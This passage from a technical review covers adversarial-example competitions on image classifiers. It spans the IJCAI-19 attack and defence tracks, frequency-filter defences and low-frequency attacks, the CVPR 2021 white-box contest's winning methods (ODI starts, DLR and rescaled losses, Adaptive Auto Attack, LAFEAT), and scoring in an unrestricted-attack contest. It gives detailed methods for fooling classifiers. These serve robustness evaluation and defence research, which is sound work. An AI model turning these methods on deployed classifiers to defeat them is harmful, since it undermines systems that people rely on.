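The third surrogate, an Inception v3 network that the team trained itself, accounted for more than half of the total gain. The new algorithm added only 1.18 points, about twice the gain from switching software libraries. The switch helped because the organisers ran at least some of their models in TensorFlow, and the two libraries process images slightly differently.

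The organisers had supplied the other two surrogates, ResNet-50 and VGG16. Wu and colleagues write that two of the supplied models were also targets, so the track was partly white-box. Even so, the attack must have failed often. If its successful changes averaged 10, a score of 34.98 means that it failed on 46% of the combinations of picture and model. Most likely it fooled the supplied models nearly every time but seldom fooled the hidden ones, which would fit with how poorly targeted attacks transfer on ImageNet.

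The method is not specific to product photographs. The networks were standard ImageNet designs, and the differences from the winning attacks of 2017 and 2018 all come from the scoring rule. The same code came only 23rd in the non-targeted track, where Wu and colleagues found that changing only squares of 7 by 7 pixels, spaced 7 pixels apart, worked best. This leaves about three quarters of the picture unchanged.

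### Filtering out fine detail

The team whose defence came fifth started from the observation that image classifiers rely heavily on texture, which makes them easy to fool with small, fine-grained changes. The team built a filter that removes fine detail from a picture, placed it inside the classifier and trained the two together with adversarial training.

The filter uses the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. Slow waves, or low frequencies, describe broad areas of light and dark, and fast waves describe edges and texture. For one colour channel of an $N$ by $N$ picture, the strength of each wave is

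$$\mathcal{F}(x)(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i (um + vn)/N}$$

The numbers $u$ and $v$ say how many times the wave repeats down and across the picture. In its simplest form, a filter of this kind multiplies the waves by a mask $B$ and transforms the result back:

$$L(x) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(B \odot \mathcal{F}(x)\big), \qquad B(u,v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for frequencies below the cutoff} \\ 0 & \text{for frequencies above it} \end{cases}$$

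The symbol $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication. A lower cutoff removes more of a perturbation but also more of the picture, such as the weave that distinguishes one fabric from another.

Like feature denoising, the filter is differentiable, so the attacks made during adversarial training can follow gradients back through it to the pixels.

The fifth-place entry combined the filter with adversarial training. Much of the 2018 winner's robustness came from adversarial training, so the fifth-place finish is weak evidence that the filter itself helped.

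### Why the filter stops some attacks

The filter is linear, so filtering an attacked picture gives the same result as filtering the picture and the perturbation $\delta$ separately and adding them:

$$L(x + \delta) = L(x) + L(\delta)$$

A low-pass filter removes the part of the perturbation above the cutoff frequency and leaves the rest unchanged. A gentler filter averages each value with its two neighbours, using weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. If an attack changes the pixels in a row by +8, −8, +8, −8 and so on, this averaging removes the perturbation completely. If the changes instead follow a smooth wave that repeats every 32 pixels, 99% of the perturbation remains.

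Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested how well filtering alone defends against an attack not designed to get past it. They attacked ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD, then filtered the attacked images at different cutoffs. The networks labelled none of the images correctly without a filter and about 40% correctly at the best cutoff. Lower cutoffs removed too much of the picture, and higher ones let too much of the perturbation through.

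An attacker who knows about the filter can do much better by keeping the perturbation below the cutoff. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) shows this with radio signals, whose receivers normally include a filter. Four standard attacks each fooled a signal classifier more than 90% of the time, but a filter cut their success rates by 48 to 53 percentage points. An attack confined to the frequencies that the filter lets through lost only 2.67 points.

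### Low-frequency attacks on the 2017 defences

Before the IJCAI-19 session, there was evidence that the best ImageNet defences had the same weakness. Yash Sharma, whose team had smoothed its gradients at CAAD, then investigated why smoothing worked. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, attacked an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, both alone and behind the image-cleaning steps of the top four defences of NIPS 2017. They used the momentum attack with a budget of 16 and restricted its perturbations to chosen frequencies.

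Sharma and colleagues tested whether restricting an attack to low frequencies helps only because it leaves fewer possibilities to search. They compared four masks that kept equal numbers of frequencies: the lowest, the middle, the highest or a random selection. In one setting, each mask kept only 18.3% of the frequencies. The low-frequency attack consistently did best, so the smaller search alone did not explain the result.

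The low-frequency attack fooled the network behind TSAIL's denoiser as often as it fooled the same network without the denoiser. The other three cleaning steps added almost no protection either. The same was true of targeted attacks with a budget of 32 if the attacker computed them on the network behind the defence. Targeted attacks computed on other networks still failed to transfer.

Restricting the attack to low frequencies did not improve it against normally trained networks, which ordinary attacks already fooled easily by using all frequencies, and sometimes weakened it. The defences had mainly removed high-frequency weaknesses and were about as vulnerable to a low-frequency attack as undefended networks. This also explains why TI, which filters out high frequencies by smoothing the gradient, helped greatly against defences but only a little against ordinary networks.

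Low-frequency changes have a disadvantage for the attacker because people can see them. Sharma and colleagues found that these changes were visible at a budget of 16 but did not alter what the picture appeared to show. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) report in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that low-frequency perturbations on ImageNet are imperceptible, but they used a budget of 4.

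### Training against what the filter lets through

Sharma and colleagues left open whether networks are inherently hard to protect against low-frequency changes or whether adversarial training rarely produces such changes. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on perturbations restricted to particular frequency ranges, and their results favour the second explanation. Networks trained against low-frequency attacks became robust to them, on both ImageNet and smaller datasets.

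This suggests a better argument for the fifth-placed defence than the removal of noise. When an attack follows gradients through a filter with a symmetric mask, the chain rule applies the same filter to the gradient:

$$\nabla_x J\big(L(x), y\big) = L\big(\nabla_z J(z, y)\big), \qquad z = L(x)$$

The gradient that reaches the pixels therefore contains only frequencies below the cutoff. Adversarial training with the filter in place concentrates on the changes that the filter cannot remove. The defences of 2017 instead placed their cleaning steps in front of networks that others had already trained. Comparing the same network trained with and without the filter, under low-frequency attack, would show how much training with the filter helps.

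The sign function turns a smooth wave into blocks with sharp edges, which puts back some high frequencies. The filter removes them again, but this does not always make the perturbation smaller. If an attack alternately raises and lowers broad stripes by 16, and the filter keeps only the lowest-frequency wave in that pattern, the wave peaks at 20.4, so the classifier receives changes larger than the attacker's original budget.

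### Different data and different networks

How much of an attack a filter can remove also depends on the images. Maiya and colleagues found that attacks on normally trained networks concentrate on high frequencies for CIFAR-10 but on low and middle frequencies for ImageNet. They argue that early successes with blurring and JPEG compression on CIFAR-10 led researchers to treat all adversarial examples as high-frequency noise. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes a perturbation's frequencies to both the data and the network.

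CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so they offer less room for separate low-frequency attacks. Sharma and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that restricting a white-box attack to the lowest 8 by 8 frequencies reduced its success rate from 54.6% to 37.0%. With only the lowest 4 by 4 frequencies (1.6% of the total), the rate was still 26.5%, about twice the network's error rate on clean pictures.

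Alibaba's shop pictures were 299 pixels wide in the attack tracks, much closer in size to ImageNet pictures than to CIFAR-10 ones. If they behaved like ImageNet pictures, a filter would have removed less of a typical perturbation than the early work on small pictures suggested. The scoring rule may have helped the defence, however. Smoothing the gradients helps a one-step attack much less when the limit is on the total change rather than the largest change, so entrants had less reason to do it than in CAAD.

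Filtering out high frequencies may also work less well for newer networks. Chen and colleagues found that much of the effect of attacks on vision transformers comes from low and middle frequencies. Even after strong filtering, the transformers' accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points lower on attacked pictures than on clean ones, whereas convolutional networks were almost equally accurate on both.

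## White-box attacks on trained defences within a fixed budget, 2021

The defence scores at CAAD came from transfer attacks, so they are a poor measure of a model's worst-case robustness. Tsinghua's TSAIL group and Alibaba Security held a white-box attack contest alongside CVPR 2021 to test how robust 30 adversarially trained models were.

A model's accuracy under attack is an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may succeed on pictures where the first one failed. Testers get a closer estimate by finding adversarial examples that earlier attacks missed.

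Dong and colleagues chose adversarially trained models partly because these produce the same output for a given input and an attacker can always compute their gradients. This choice excluded defences such as the coarse rounding used at CAAD, which require attacks designed specifically for them.

### The rules

Entrants submitted code for a non-targeted attack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. In the first stage, the organisers ran each attack on 13 CIFAR-10 models and two ImageNet models, using 1,000 images from each dataset. The top 100 teams then faced another 15 models, split the same way, which the organisers kept secret to prevent teams from tuning their attacks to them. For the final, the organisers reran the top 20 teams' attacks on the secret models, using 10,000 images from each dataset.

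The secret models included the feature denoising network from CAAD. Seven of the 15 came from the organisers' own papers, including five from a single paper on training tricks, so the set was less varied than its size suggests.

The score of an attack $A$ was the average error rate it caused:

$$\mathrm{Score}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{M_i \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x_j, y_j) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\big[M_i(A(x_j)) \neq y_j\big]$$

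Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of models, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pictures with their correct labels, and the bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Every model has the same weight, so fooling one model on another 15% of the pictures adds one point to the score. The score also includes pictures that a model mislabels without any attack.

An attack could use fewer than 100 gradient calculations and 200 forward passes per picture on average. A forward pass computes the model's scores, or logits, for a picture, and each gradient calculation includes one forward pass. The whole run had to finish within three hours on an Nvidia V100 graphics card, while the organisers' baseline of 100 PGD steps took less than two. Attackers could use the logits and any gradients computed from them, but not the layers inside the network.

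Because the limits were averages, steps saved on one picture could be used on another. S3L, the team that came third, ran PGD on the models and found a similar pattern in many of them. Attacks succeeded easily on about 50% of the pictures and almost never on about 40%. The remaining 10% had adversarial examples that took many steps to find, and S3L expected these pictures to decide the ranking. If a program with a budget of a million gradient calculations for 10,000 pictures used only ten on each picture in the first two groups, it would have 910 left for each of the other 1,000.

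The final scores of the top six teams were very close.

| Place | Team | Final score | Most distinctive part of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green hand | 51.104 | Starting points biased towards directions that work |
| 2 | UM-SIAT | 50.961 | A rescaled loss |
| 3 | S3L | 50.955 | A trial at twice the budget to find hopeless pictures |
| 4 | BorderLine | 50.895 | Starting points based on the logits of real pictures |
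| 5 | Kanra | 50.888 | Many short restarts, then long runs from the best results |
| 6 | BalaBala2020 | 50.887 | A perturbation shared between pictures |

### Starting points that change the output

PGD increases the loss step by step from a random starting point and may get stuck, so testers usually run it several times from different starts. The standard way to choose a start is to add random noise to the input within the budget, but this hardly changes the network's output.

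A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose that a logit depends equally strongly on all of them, and that moving one value by the full budget changes the logit by one unit. Moving every value by the full budget in the right direction then changes the logit by 3,072 units. Random offsets mostly cancel, so they typically change it by only 32 units, about 1% as much. The restarts therefore begin with nearly the same logits.

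Tashiro, Song and Ermon, in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, proposed choosing a random direction in the space of logits instead. Their method, output-diversified initialisation (ODI), draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each class and takes a few gradient steps that push the logits in that direction:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_k + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, w^{\top} l(x_k)\big)\Big)$$

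Here $w$ is the list of random numbers, $l(x_k)$ is the list of logits and $\eta$ is the step size. If $w$ is 0.9 for "deer" and −0.7 for "dog", the steps change the picture to raise its deer score and lower its dog score, whatever it shows. After two such steps, the attack switches to PGD. Each restart uses a new $w$.

Tashiro and colleagues found that, on a robust CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the logits of two starting points was 0.38 with random noise and 6.41 with ODI. With equal computation, ODI lowered that model's accuracy under PGD by 1.6 percentage points and the feature denoising network's by 1.2. A tuned version lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 44.00% with 3,000 steps per image, while the best earlier attack needed 180,000 steps to reach 44.03%.

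Five of the top six teams used ODI or a variant. BorderLine consisted of Jiadong Lin and Chuanbiao Song, two of the inventors of the SI-NI transfer attack. They argued that ODI's random list of numbers may not resemble anything the network would output, so they picked another picture at random and moved the attacked picture's logits towards that picture's logits, measuring closeness by the angle between the two sets of logits. BalaBala2020 noticed that most successful attacks end in one of the two most likely wrong classes, so after each ODI start it took five steps towards both.

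### Step sizes that shrink

With a fixed step size, the sign function moves every pixel by the same amount at every step, so a value that should settle at +5 may jump back and forth between +4 and +6. Small steps avoid this but explore too little. green hand therefore started each run with large steps and shrank them along a cosine curve:

$$\eta_i = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\Big(1 + \cos\frac{\pi i}{T}\Big)$$

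Here $i$ counts the steps since the last restart and $T$ is the length of the run. The team set the largest step to 8/255, the whole CIFAR-10 budget, and the smallest to a thousandth of that. On the 0 to 255 scale, a 20-step run starts with a step of 8, falls to 4 halfway through and ends at about 0.06.

The other five teams also varied the step size. BorderLine set it to twice the budget for the first five steps of a run and a quarter of the budget afterwards. It added momentum only in the later phase, because the early directions were too unreliable to accumulate.

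### Losses that do not vanish

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, can leave an attacker without a gradient. If $z$ is the list of logits and $p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $i$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class $y$, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so both terms nearly disappear. Suppose the correct logit exceeds all the others by 110. Each wrong class then has a probability of about $10^{-48}$, which the number format that networks normally use rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, so PGD does not move the picture. Dividing all the logits by 100 would restore the gradient without changing the predicted class.

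Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, document a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. It kept 79.67% accuracy under their improved version of PGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.16% under a similar attack with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. For a non-targeted attack, their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

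$$\mathrm{DLR}(z, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 9, 7 and 4 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/5. Multiplying all three by 100 gives the same result.

UM-SIAT kept cross-entropy but rescaled the logits before computing it. This loss came from *Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021). Yu and Gao were the team's two members.

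$$J_{\mathrm{resc}}(z, y) = J\!\left(\frac{z}{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i},\; y\right)$$

The divisor is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. After the division this margin is always 1, so a network that had a margin of 110 looks only moderately confident. The program presumably treats the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient, since a margin that is always 1 has a gradient of zero. Unlike DLR, this loss still takes every class into account.

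Kanra addressed a different problem, which is that the gradient of one term in the plain margin loss can outweigh the gradient of the other. This loss is the strongest wrong logit minus the correct one. In the first half of each short run, Kanra used only one of the two terms, switching between them at each restart. It used the full margin in the second half.

### Choosing a wrong class

A non-targeted attack tends to pursue whichever wrong class is closest at the start, and this may fail. Targeting the wrong classes one at a time takes more computation but gives the attack several chances to succeed. Croce and Hein compared the two approaches with the DLR loss on 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. Targeting the nine highest-scoring wrong classes did better on 35 of them. On one CIFAR-10 model, the targeted attacks lowered accuracy from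 48.41% to 35.93%.

BorderLine chose a new target class at every restart, starting with the most likely wrong class. To adapt to a secret model, UM-SIAT first ran a short trial of its non-targeted attack, followed by targeted attacks on three likely classes. If accuracy dropped sharply during the targeted attacks, the program treated the model as weak and divided the remaining steps among nine target classes. Otherwise it used them all for the non-targeted attack.

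### Deciding which pictures to attack

Most of the leading programs stopped working on an image as soon as the model mislabelled it. Recognising images on which no attack can succeed is harder, because a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

S3L first attacked each picture with twice the permitted budget. On CIFAR-10, it took five steps of size 4 with a limit of 16, instead of the permitted 8. The program dropped any picture on which this attack failed. For the rest, it cut the perturbation back to 8, and the reduced perturbation sometimes already fooled the model. The team put the rate of wrongly dropped pictures at about 0.01%.

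green hand judged difficulty by the loss, dropping pictures whose loss stayed low, and made each restart longer for those that remained. Its 17 restarts ranged from 10 to 60 steps. If the lengths rose evenly, a picture that went through all of them would use about 595 steps, six times the permitted average, which was possible only because most pictures left early.

Kanra spent four fifths of its steps on six-step restarts, then used the rest for longer runs from the results with the highest loss. BalaBala2020 added up the perturbations it had found for different images and tried the sum on other images at the start of each restart. Trying the sum needs only forward passes, and the rules allowed twice as many of those as gradient calculations.

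### What the gaps between scores mean

BorderLine measured how much each part of its attack contributed in the first stage. Subtracting the score from 100 gives the 15 models' average accuracy under attack.

| Version of the attack | Score | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18 | 53.82 |
| PGD with ODI | 51.76 | 48.24 |
| With a new target class at each restart | 52.09 | 47.91 |
| With momentum | 52.23 | 47.77 |
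| With real pictures' logits in place of random directions | 52.40 | 47.60 |

Testing these models with the team's version of PGD would overstate their accuracy under attack by at least 6.2 percentage points on average. Better starting points for the attack reduced this error by 5.6 percentage points, and the team's other additions reduced it by 0.6. Momentum, which had doubled the success rate of some transfer attacks, contributed 0.14 percentage points.

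In the final, only 0.217 points separated first place from sixth. The final covered 150,000 combinations of picture and model, so the gap was about 325 combinations, or 22 pictures in 10,000 for each model. UM-SIAT finished nine combinations ahead of S3L, and Kanra finished one or two ahead of BalaBala2020. All of these attacks except perhaps UM-SIAT's involve random choices, so a second run could easily have changed the order below first place.

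The spread is so narrow that a developer's choice among the six attacks would hardly affect a defence's average result. It also suggests that the attacks were close to the true worst case, though teams that use the same method can all miss the same weaknesses. UM-SIAT's result is the best evidence against this, because its description mentions no diversified starts and it still came within 0.15 points of the winner.

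An average over 15 models can hide large errors on a few of them. The table below gives the percentage accuracy of five CIFAR-10 defences under successively stronger tests. The last column comes from Yu and colleagues. The others come from *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), in which green hand's members published their method.

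| Defence | Developers' claim | PGD | PGD with ODI | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.43 | 54.02 | 53.31 | 53.08 | 53.01 | 52.94 |
| Misclassification-aware training | 65.04 | 58.09 | 56.80 | 56.29 | 56.20 | 56.07 |
| Feature scattering | 60.60 | 54.63 | 42.91 | 36.62 | 36.31 | 35.94 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.70 | 66.72 | 49.35 | 36.45 | 36.21 | 35.14 |
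| Manifold regularisation | 77.68 | 52.77 | 19.73 | 1.35 | 0.89 | 0.21 |

For TRADES, even plain PGD comes within about one point of the strongest test, but manifold regularisation loses almost all of its claimed accuracy under the strongest test. The PGD in this table already uses shrinking steps and the margin loss. With a fixed step, Yu and colleagues' PGD left manifold regularisation at 77.68%, exactly the figure its developers had claimed. The large gap that BorderLine measured between PGD and ODI probably came mostly from a few models of this kind, since feature scattering was one of the first-stage targets. If a defence's accuracy keeps falling as the test improves, the defence has at least partly masked its gradients, and its developers' figure is a poor guide to its worst-case accuracy.

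### AutoAttack

By the time of the contest, AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, was already a standard tool for catching such defences. It runs four attacks and counts a picture as broken if any one succeeds. Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy loss and the other the targeted form of DLR loss. Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, starting at twice the budget, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best picture found so far.

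The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, so masked gradients do not affect it. None of the four attacks needs tuning for a new defence.

The four attacks fail on different models. On the model where it did worst, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the most effective of the four did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with DLR.

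Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 models that give deterministic answers and found lower accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one. Accuracy was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. The exception was Qin and colleagues' network, which was trained with a penalty on sharply curving loss. Its developers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps, and AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of theirs.

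AutoAttack needs much more computation than the contest allowed. If no attack succeeds on an image, AutoAttack runs up to 1,900 iterations of its gradient-based attacks and 5,000 random trials on it. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### The winning method after the contest

Adaptive Auto Attack, the published form of green hand's method, uses the biased starts and drops difficult pictures. In the first restart, it draws random ODI directions and records those that lead to a successful attack. It then checks whether the numbers recorded for each class have a positive or negative sum. In later restarts, it draws the number for the correct class mostly from the side of zero that matches its sum. It also picks one other class at random and sets its number to 0.8 or −0.8, matching the sign of that class's sum. The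 numbers for the remaining classes stay random.

Useful starting directions differ between models. For most defences, a good start lowers the correct logit and raises a wrong one, as one would expect. For feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, successful starts tended to raise both, and for manifold regularisation they raised the correct logit and lowered the wrong one. Liu, Cheng and colleagues suspect that masked gradients explain this. The gradient near the original image may point the wrong way, in which case an attack would do better by first moving elsewhere.

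To test the idea, the team compared random directions, learned directions and the exact reverse of the learned ones, at equal numbers of steps. On seven of 11 models, learning the directions lowered accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.18 points. On manifold regularisation, accuracy was 9.99% with random directions, 7.75% with learned ones and 24.82% with reversed ones.

At each restart, the method drops the images with the lowest loss, removing another 10% of the total each time until it has dropped 90%. It then drops images more slowly and stops at 97%. Each run is five steps longer than the last, from 25 up to 50.

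On nearly 50 models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method left accuracy an average of 0.1 points lower than AutoAttack did, with 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer gradient calculations. A 0.1-point difference would hardly change a developer's claims about a model, so the method's advantage is its speed, which might lead developers to test their models far more often.

The method saves less computation on the defences where a thorough test matters most. It needed only about 2.7 times fewer forward passes and 1.5 times fewer gradient calculations on feature scattering and two similar defences, and roughly 5 and 2.7 times fewer on robust ImageNet models. The paper also reports that the method leaves models with lower accuracy than AutoAttack does "in all cases", but its appendix shows ties at 29.62% on a robust ImageNet model and at zero on an undefended one.

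The comparison with PGD and ODI is less even. Liu, Cheng and colleagues gave those attacks 100 steps per image, the contest's limit. Their reported totals for their own method work out at about 130 to 220 gradient calculations per image on most CIFAR-10 models, and more than 500 on the feature scattering model. Some of their method's lead over ODI in the table above therefore comes from extra computation.

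### Attacking the layers inside

UM-SIAT's rescaled loss was one part of LAFEAT, an attack that Yu and colleagues had published earlier in 2021. The rest of LAFEAT uses a network's internal features, which the contest rules prohibited.

LAFEAT first trains a small classifier on the output of an intermediate layer, leaving the defended network unchanged. It then attacks a weighted mixture of the two sets of logits, each divided by its own lead:

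$$z = \beta\, \frac{z_{\mathrm{out}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{out}}} + (1 - \beta)\, \frac{z_{\mathrm{mid}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{mid}}}$$

Here $z_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the network's own logits, $z_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the added classifier's logits, and each $\sigma$ is the correct class's lead over the other classes in the corresponding logits. The weight $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, and the attack tries several values. Once the added classifier gives a wrong answer, the attack focuses on the network's own output. The idea is that a defence may flatten the loss at the output while features a few layers earlier remain easy to disturb, and the later layers carry the disturbance forward. In most networks, the second-to-last block was the weakest point.

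With six values of $\beta$, LAFEAT reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 20 of the CIFAR-10 defences that Yu and colleagues tested. It needed at most 6,000 forward passes per picture, while AutoAttack needed up to 8,300. The LAFEAT column in the table comes from a longer version that may need 100,000 passes per picture. The gains on well-trained models were again about 0.1 points.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues call LAFEAT impractical because it needs a new component for each defence and testers often lack the training data. The second objection seems overstated, because Yu and colleagues found that training the added classifiers on the images under attack instead made almost no difference if there were enough of them.

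### ARES and evaluation since the contest

The contest ran on ARES (Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety), Tsinghua's open-source software for testing models. Afterwards, the organisers set up a public benchmark with three standard attacks and the top five attacks from the contest. Anyone could upload a new attack or defence to it.

By February 2023 the benchmark had a broader purpose. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents it as ARES-Bench, with 55 ImageNet models, both ordinary and adversarially trained. The researchers came from Tsinghua, Alibaba, RealAI and other institutions, and several had organised the contest.

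ARES-Bench plots accuracy against perturbation size, whereas the contest used a single budget for each dataset. If one model scores 70% at a budget of 2 and 20% at 8, while another scores 60% and 35%, their ranking depends on which budget the tester chooses. One group found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks and another found no difference, a disagreement that Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute to different budgets.

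They also tested the models on collections of unattacked pictures that differ from the training data, such as sketches and objects seen from unusual angles. For a given network design, adversarial training improved accuracy under attack but reduced it on most of these collections. A model that scores well against the contest's attacks may therefore still be inaccurate on unfamiliar pictures.

*RobustBench* (2020) uses AutoAttack rather than the contest's attacks, and its leaderboard soon covered more than 120 models. Like the contest, the leaderboard excludes models that give random answers or have no usable gradient, because AutoAttack may overstate their robustness. Bunzel's review shows that researchers still rely on these scores in 2026. The attacks from 2021 would lower most scores by about a tenth of a point, which is probably too little to justify retesting every model and losing comparability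 with older results.

A fixed test can still miss a weakness specific to one defence, so careful testers also design an attack for that defence. Such an attack lowered the leading MeanSparse model's score on CIFAR-10 by about two points, roughly 20 times the average gain of Adaptive Auto Attack over AutoAttack.

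## Unrestricted attacks on ImageNet judged by people, 2021

In the other contest held with CVPR 2021, attackers knew nothing about the target models but could change a picture as much as they liked, provided a person would still see the same thing in it. The white-box contest gave attackers full access to the models but allowed only slight changes to each pixel. Su (2021), in *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K*, advertised the unrestricted contest as the first online contest of its kind with no limit on the size of the change. The advertised prizes were 20,000 dollars for first place and a fast track into Alibaba Security's graduate recruitment for the top 20 teams.

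Google researchers had proposed an unrestricted contest three years earlier. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) described a format in which a defence would lose if it made even one confident mistake about a picture of a bird or a bicycle. Alibaba and Tsinghua instead scored attackers on thousands of pictures.

### Three stages and hidden targets

The organisers chose 15 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, all of which the target models labelled correctly, and divided them into three sets of 5,000. In stage I, entrants altered the first set on their own computers and uploaded the results. Stage II lasted seven days and used the second set and new target models. For the final, teams submitted their programs, the organisers ran them on the third set, and people scored the results.

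The stage I targets were EfficientNet-B5, ResNeXt-101 and Inception v4, from three different network families. For stage II, the organisers switched to the larger EfficientNet-L2, ResNeSt-269 and ViT-Large, a vision transformer. In both stages they padded and blurred each picture before classifying it, which removes some of the fine detail that many attacks rely on.

Chen and colleagues do not state whether a picture had to fool all three networks. Their published success rates are all multiples of 0.02%, or one picture in 5,000, so each picture evidently counted as a single success or failure rather than once per network.

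The ten teams with the best stage II scores went through to the final, and experts chose ten more without seeing the teams' names. Chen and colleagues say in one place that these ten came from ranks 11 to 30, and in another that they came from ranks 11 to 50. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, by the winners Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), gives the number of teams as 1,559 instead of about one hundred, probably because it includes every team that registered.

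### The machine score

In the first two stages, a program multiplied the success rate by two measures of image quality:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times S \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{\min(\mathrm{FID},\, 200)}{200}} \times \sqrt{1 - 2\,(c - 0.2)}$$

Here $S$ is the share of pictures that fooled the targets, and $c$ is the LPIPS distance, clipped to the range 0.2 to 0.7. Both square roots lie between 0 and 1.

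FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two whole collections of pictures. An Inception network computes a list of features for each picture, and FID compares the averages of these features and how they vary together:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu - \hat{\mu} \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma + \hat{\Sigma} - 2\,(\Sigma \hat{\Sigma})^{1/2}\Big)$$

$\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean vector and covariance matrix of the clean pictures' features, and $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\Sigma}$ are those of the attacked pictures' features. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The FID is zero when the two collections are identical.

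LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares each attacked picture with its own original. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, give the formula as

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, \hat{x}) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\lVert \omega_l \odot \big(\theta^{l}_{hw} - \hat{\theta}^{l}_{hw}\big) \big\rVert_2^2$$

A VGG network processes both pictures. Its layer $l$ produces feature maps with $H_l$ rows and $W_l$ columns. The list $\theta^l_{hw}$ contains the original picture's normalised feature values at position $(h, w)$, and $\hat{\theta}^l_{hw}$ contains the attacked picture's values at the same position. The weights $\omega_l$ set how much each channel counts. Two pictures can therefore differ in many pixels and still have a small LPIPS distance if the network computes similar features for them.

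The organisers needed both measures because FID does not compare each submitted picture with its original. An entrant could have submitted unrelated photographs that networks already misclassify, and these might have looked natural enough to get a good FID score. LPIPS would have penalised them for not resembling the originals.

Suppose an attack fools the targets on 80% of the pictures, with an FID of 20 and an average LPIPS distance of 0.25. The FID factor is $\sqrt{1 - 0.1} = 0.949$. The LPIPS factor is $\sqrt{1 - 2 \times 0.05}$, which is also 0.949. Their product is 0.9, so the score is 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 72.

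### The human score

In the final, five annotators compared each successful adversarial image with its original. They voted on whether its meaning had stayed the same, and each gave its quality a mark from 1 to 5. The final score was

$$\text{final score} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{successes}} s_i \times \frac{q_i}{5}$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the majority thought the meaning was unchanged and 0 otherwise, and $q_i$ is the average quality mark. A picture that kept its meaning and got an average mark of 3 earned 0.6 points, and 5,000 perfect pictures would have earned 5,000.

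Chen and colleagues list the quality levels from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), but the scale must have run the other way in practice, because they also treat 5 as the best possible average and a higher average as an achievement. With the levels as listed, the formula would have given the most points to the worst images.

The annotators were to give the top mark to an image that was basically consistent with the original. An attack that convincingly turned a red car blue would still have shown a car and might have looked natural, but it would not have met that description. Both scores therefore rewarded small changes, even though the rules allowed large ones.

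### Finding the smallest sufficient change

The winning team, AdvRandom, used the combined update with momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients (MI, DI and TI), but chose a separate perturbation budget for each picture. The program tried budgets of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 in turn and stopped at the first that seemed large enough.

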